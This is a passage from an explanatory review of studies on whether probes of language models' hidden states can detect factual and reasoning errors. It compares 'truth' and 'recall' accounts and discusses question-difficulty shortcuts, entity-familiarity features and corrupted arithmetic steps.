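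But the probe still does better than chance, and its lead over answer probability is far larger on associated errors (0.20 for Llama and 0.17 for Mistral) than on unassociated ones (0.07 and 0.03). So the hidden states contain information about associated errors that the answer's probability doesn't. Cheang and colleagues fairly call the performance far from reliable enough for use, but it isn't the result one would expect if the states held only the strength of recall. Their probe also read only the last layer, just before the answer began, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer itself.

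About 16 percent of Llama's errors were associated. The share rose to 29 percent for the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and fell to about 1 percent for the least popular. People presumably ask about popular subjects more often, so associated errors may be more common in everyday use than in the test.

Fine-tuning had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors. It then declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined about 30 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, the refusal rate for new questions of that kind rose to only 33 percent.

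### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly precise location for one of the signals that a probe might read. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features out of many thousands. In the Gemma 2 models, it found one feature that is active on names the model can recall facts about, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another that is active on names it can't, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features work for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

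These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest chat model declined to answer nearly every question, even one about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

These features signal familiarity, and they are active at the name itself, before the model has produced an answer. They are useful against invented biographies but can't catch a wrong answer about Obama's birthplace, because Obama is a familiar name whether the model answers Honolulu or Chicago. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that predict incorrect answers and seem to represent uncertainty, so a probe can use more than familiarity with a name.

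The two views therefore imply different results for confident errors. If models encode truth in their hidden states, a probe trained on the right kind of task should distinguish confident false answers from confident true ones. If the states mostly reflect recall, a probe should catch a confident invention about an unfamiliar person but miss a confident mistake about a famous one.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, propose that probes draw on two kinds of evidence. In 12 models, they blocked attention from the key words of the question and checked whether a probe's prediction about the answer changed. The prediction changed for some answers, mostly those about well-known subjects. It stayed the same for others, which were more often about obscure subjects, and it also changed little when they gave the model the answer without the question.

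If a probe gives the same output for "Columbia" with or without the question, it can't be measuring whether Columbia is the right answer. Its output may instead depend on how plausible or familiar the text is, unless the response repeats enough of the question to be judged alone. This fits the recall view rather well. For well-known subjects, the probe relies on information flow from the question to the answer, which Cheang and colleagues found to be just as strong in associated errors as in correct answers.

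Luo and colleagues report that answers were right more often when blocking the question changed the probe's label. This may be partly an artifact of the method. If blocking the question makes a probe label almost every answer "wrong", then nearly all the labels that change will belong to answers it had previously labeled "right", and those would be more likely to be right anyway.

### Hard questions

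A probe may succeed simply by recognizing hard questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one popular dataset was close to either 0 or 100 percent in many subject areas. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 science questions right and 30 of 100 history questions. A probe that uses only the subject, and rates every history answer as riskier than every science answer, has an AUROC of 0.81. The form of the question has a similar effect, since a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than an open one.

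Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from the question and subtract it. They conclude that existing methods depend heavily on shortcuts from the question, which fail on new kinds of questions. The subtraction assumes that the question's contribution is separate from the rest of the detector's performance. The two may overlap, so the result is a rough estimate at best.

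*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used a cleaner test, which holds difficulty fixed, to study the confidence that models state in words. It grouped questions by how many of three other models had solved them and made comparisons only within each group. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. So even a signal in the output can contain information beyond difficulty, although difficulty still varies a lot within each of the four groups.

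Kirin compared two answers to the same logic puzzle, so difficulty was the same for both. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, Kirin's probe picked the right answer in 74 percent of pairs, against 52 percent for log-probabilities combined with facts about the puzzle, a gap that difficulty can't explain.

The probe may be detecting haste rather than error. In 78 percent of a larger set of 237 pairs, the final answer came sooner in the wrong attempt than in the right one. In those pairs, the probe ranked the right answer higher 76 percent of the time. In the remaining 52 pairs, it did so 52 percent of the time, no better than chance. Almost none of the answers had appeared in the text the probe used, so it apparently detected early signs that the model was about to answer too quickly. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well, at 75 percent.

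In this experiment, then, the signal reflected how the model was reaching its answer, and it was visible in the text. It also hasn't been found elsewhere. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 53 percent of 253 pairs on school arithmetic, and in 57 percent of 102 pairs with a related model on the logic puzzles. Neither figure is clearly above chance. Orgad and colleagues' experiment with 30 samples also compares answers to a single question, but their probe could read the finished answer, which already contains any mistake.

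### Detecting a corrupted step without predicting the result

A mistake in a model's input may be easier to detect than a mistake in its output. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of one step with a wrong number, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They tested four models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. Linear probes distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model, while the best output score for each model had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69. The probes also detected kinds of corruption absent from their training data, with AUROCs above 0.91.

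The same probes couldn't predict which corrupted problems would end in failure, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying, meaning that the model has encoded the corruption but the information doesn't affect its answer.

This is good evidence that a probe trained to detect one fact about a computation won't necessarily predict another. It is weaker evidence that hidden states contain no sign of a coming failure, for two reasons. First, Goel and colleagues trained the probes to recognize corruption, not to predict failure. Second, by the paper's formula, a failure is a problem that the model got wrong with the corrupted step but right without it. The models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems in standard mode, so most of the "non-failures" were problems they got wrong either way. A probe that perfectly predicted wrong final answers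 could therefore score badly at predicting these failures.

The near-perfect detection also calls for some caution, since most of it was already present after the first layer, where the AUROC jumped by about 0.4. One layer seems too little to check the arithmetic, so something simpler about the altered text may have helped the probes. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step, the share of cases the probe flagged fell from nearly 100 percent to between 32 and 39 percent, but accuracy didn't improve to match.

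### Failures that a correctness probe overlooks

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* asks which wrong solutions a correctness probe misses. The researchers took incorrect solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, restarted the reasoning from many points along the way, and counted how often it then reached the right answer. This gave them three kinds of failure:

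- In a *capability gap*, the model almost never succeeds, even from the beginning.
- In a *near miss*, the right answer stays within reach throughout.
- In a *lost solution* (the paper's name is PIT), success is possible up to a certain step and almost never after it.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correctness probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81 percent of the lost solutions, and so missed them. The rate for capability gaps was within two points of that, but for near misses it was only 47 percent. In other words, the probe was best at catching mistakes that the model might well have avoided on another try, and resampling has a good chance of exposing those anyway. (The errors it missed weren't necessarily repeated ones. A model can fail every time and give a different wrong answer each time.)

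The correctness probe rated a lost solution as more likely to be right than a near miss in 76 percent of pairs, but a different probe on the same hidden states did so in only 40 percent. The first result could be taken as support for the recall view, because the steps after a mistake may follow from it as smoothly as they would from a correct result, leaving little for a probe to detect. The second probe, however, was trained on how often restarted solutions succeeded, which by definition is lower at the end of a lost solution. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the whole reason for the gap. Whatever the reason, an error that one probe misses may still be readable from the hidden states.

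Finding *where* a solution went wrong was harder still. The decisive step usually comes late, about 70 to 75 percent of the way through, so the baseline was a rule that guesses a late step from the solution's length alone. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to locate the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes did beat it in one of two training setups, which suggests that the hidden states contain a little information about the location. The labels came from at most 16 restarts at each point, so they may be too noisy for a probe to learn much more.

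### Errors that one model's states can't reveal

On either view, hidden states should not mark a falsehood as false if the model has learned it as a fact. If a model has stored nothing that contradicts the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, a truth signal would mark the claim as true, and a recall signal would show only that the model had recalled it. A probe might still flag the claim because the question resembles others that the model answers wrongly, but it would then flag a true answer to that question as well.

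The truth view and the recall view disagree about errors where the model has the right answer available but a strong association leads it to a wrong one. On the truth view, probes are most useful for these errors. On the recall view, probes can't detect them, and they are most common on well-known subjects, where users have least reason to be suspicious. Cheang and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.69 fall between what the two views predict. They didn't check whether the models could give the right answer when asked in another way, so some of their associated errors may be learned falsehoods, which would lower the AUROCs. Simhi and colleagues did check, and their probes did about as well on high-certainty errors as on errors in general, so their result is the better evidence for the truth view on the disputed errors.

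Even if hidden states register error, the available probes may be unable to detect it on a task that has no labelled examples for training a probe.

Confidently invented answers about obscure subjects should be detectable on either view, because the subject is unfamiliar. But the evidence for this is weaker than the AUROCs above 0.9 suggest. In most of Cheang and colleagues' unassociated errors, the model spread its probability widely, so answer probability caught them nearly as well as hidden states did. A second model, which Tan and colleagues used, has its own associations and may not share the first model's mistake, but it probably will if the mistake is a falsehood repeated across the web.
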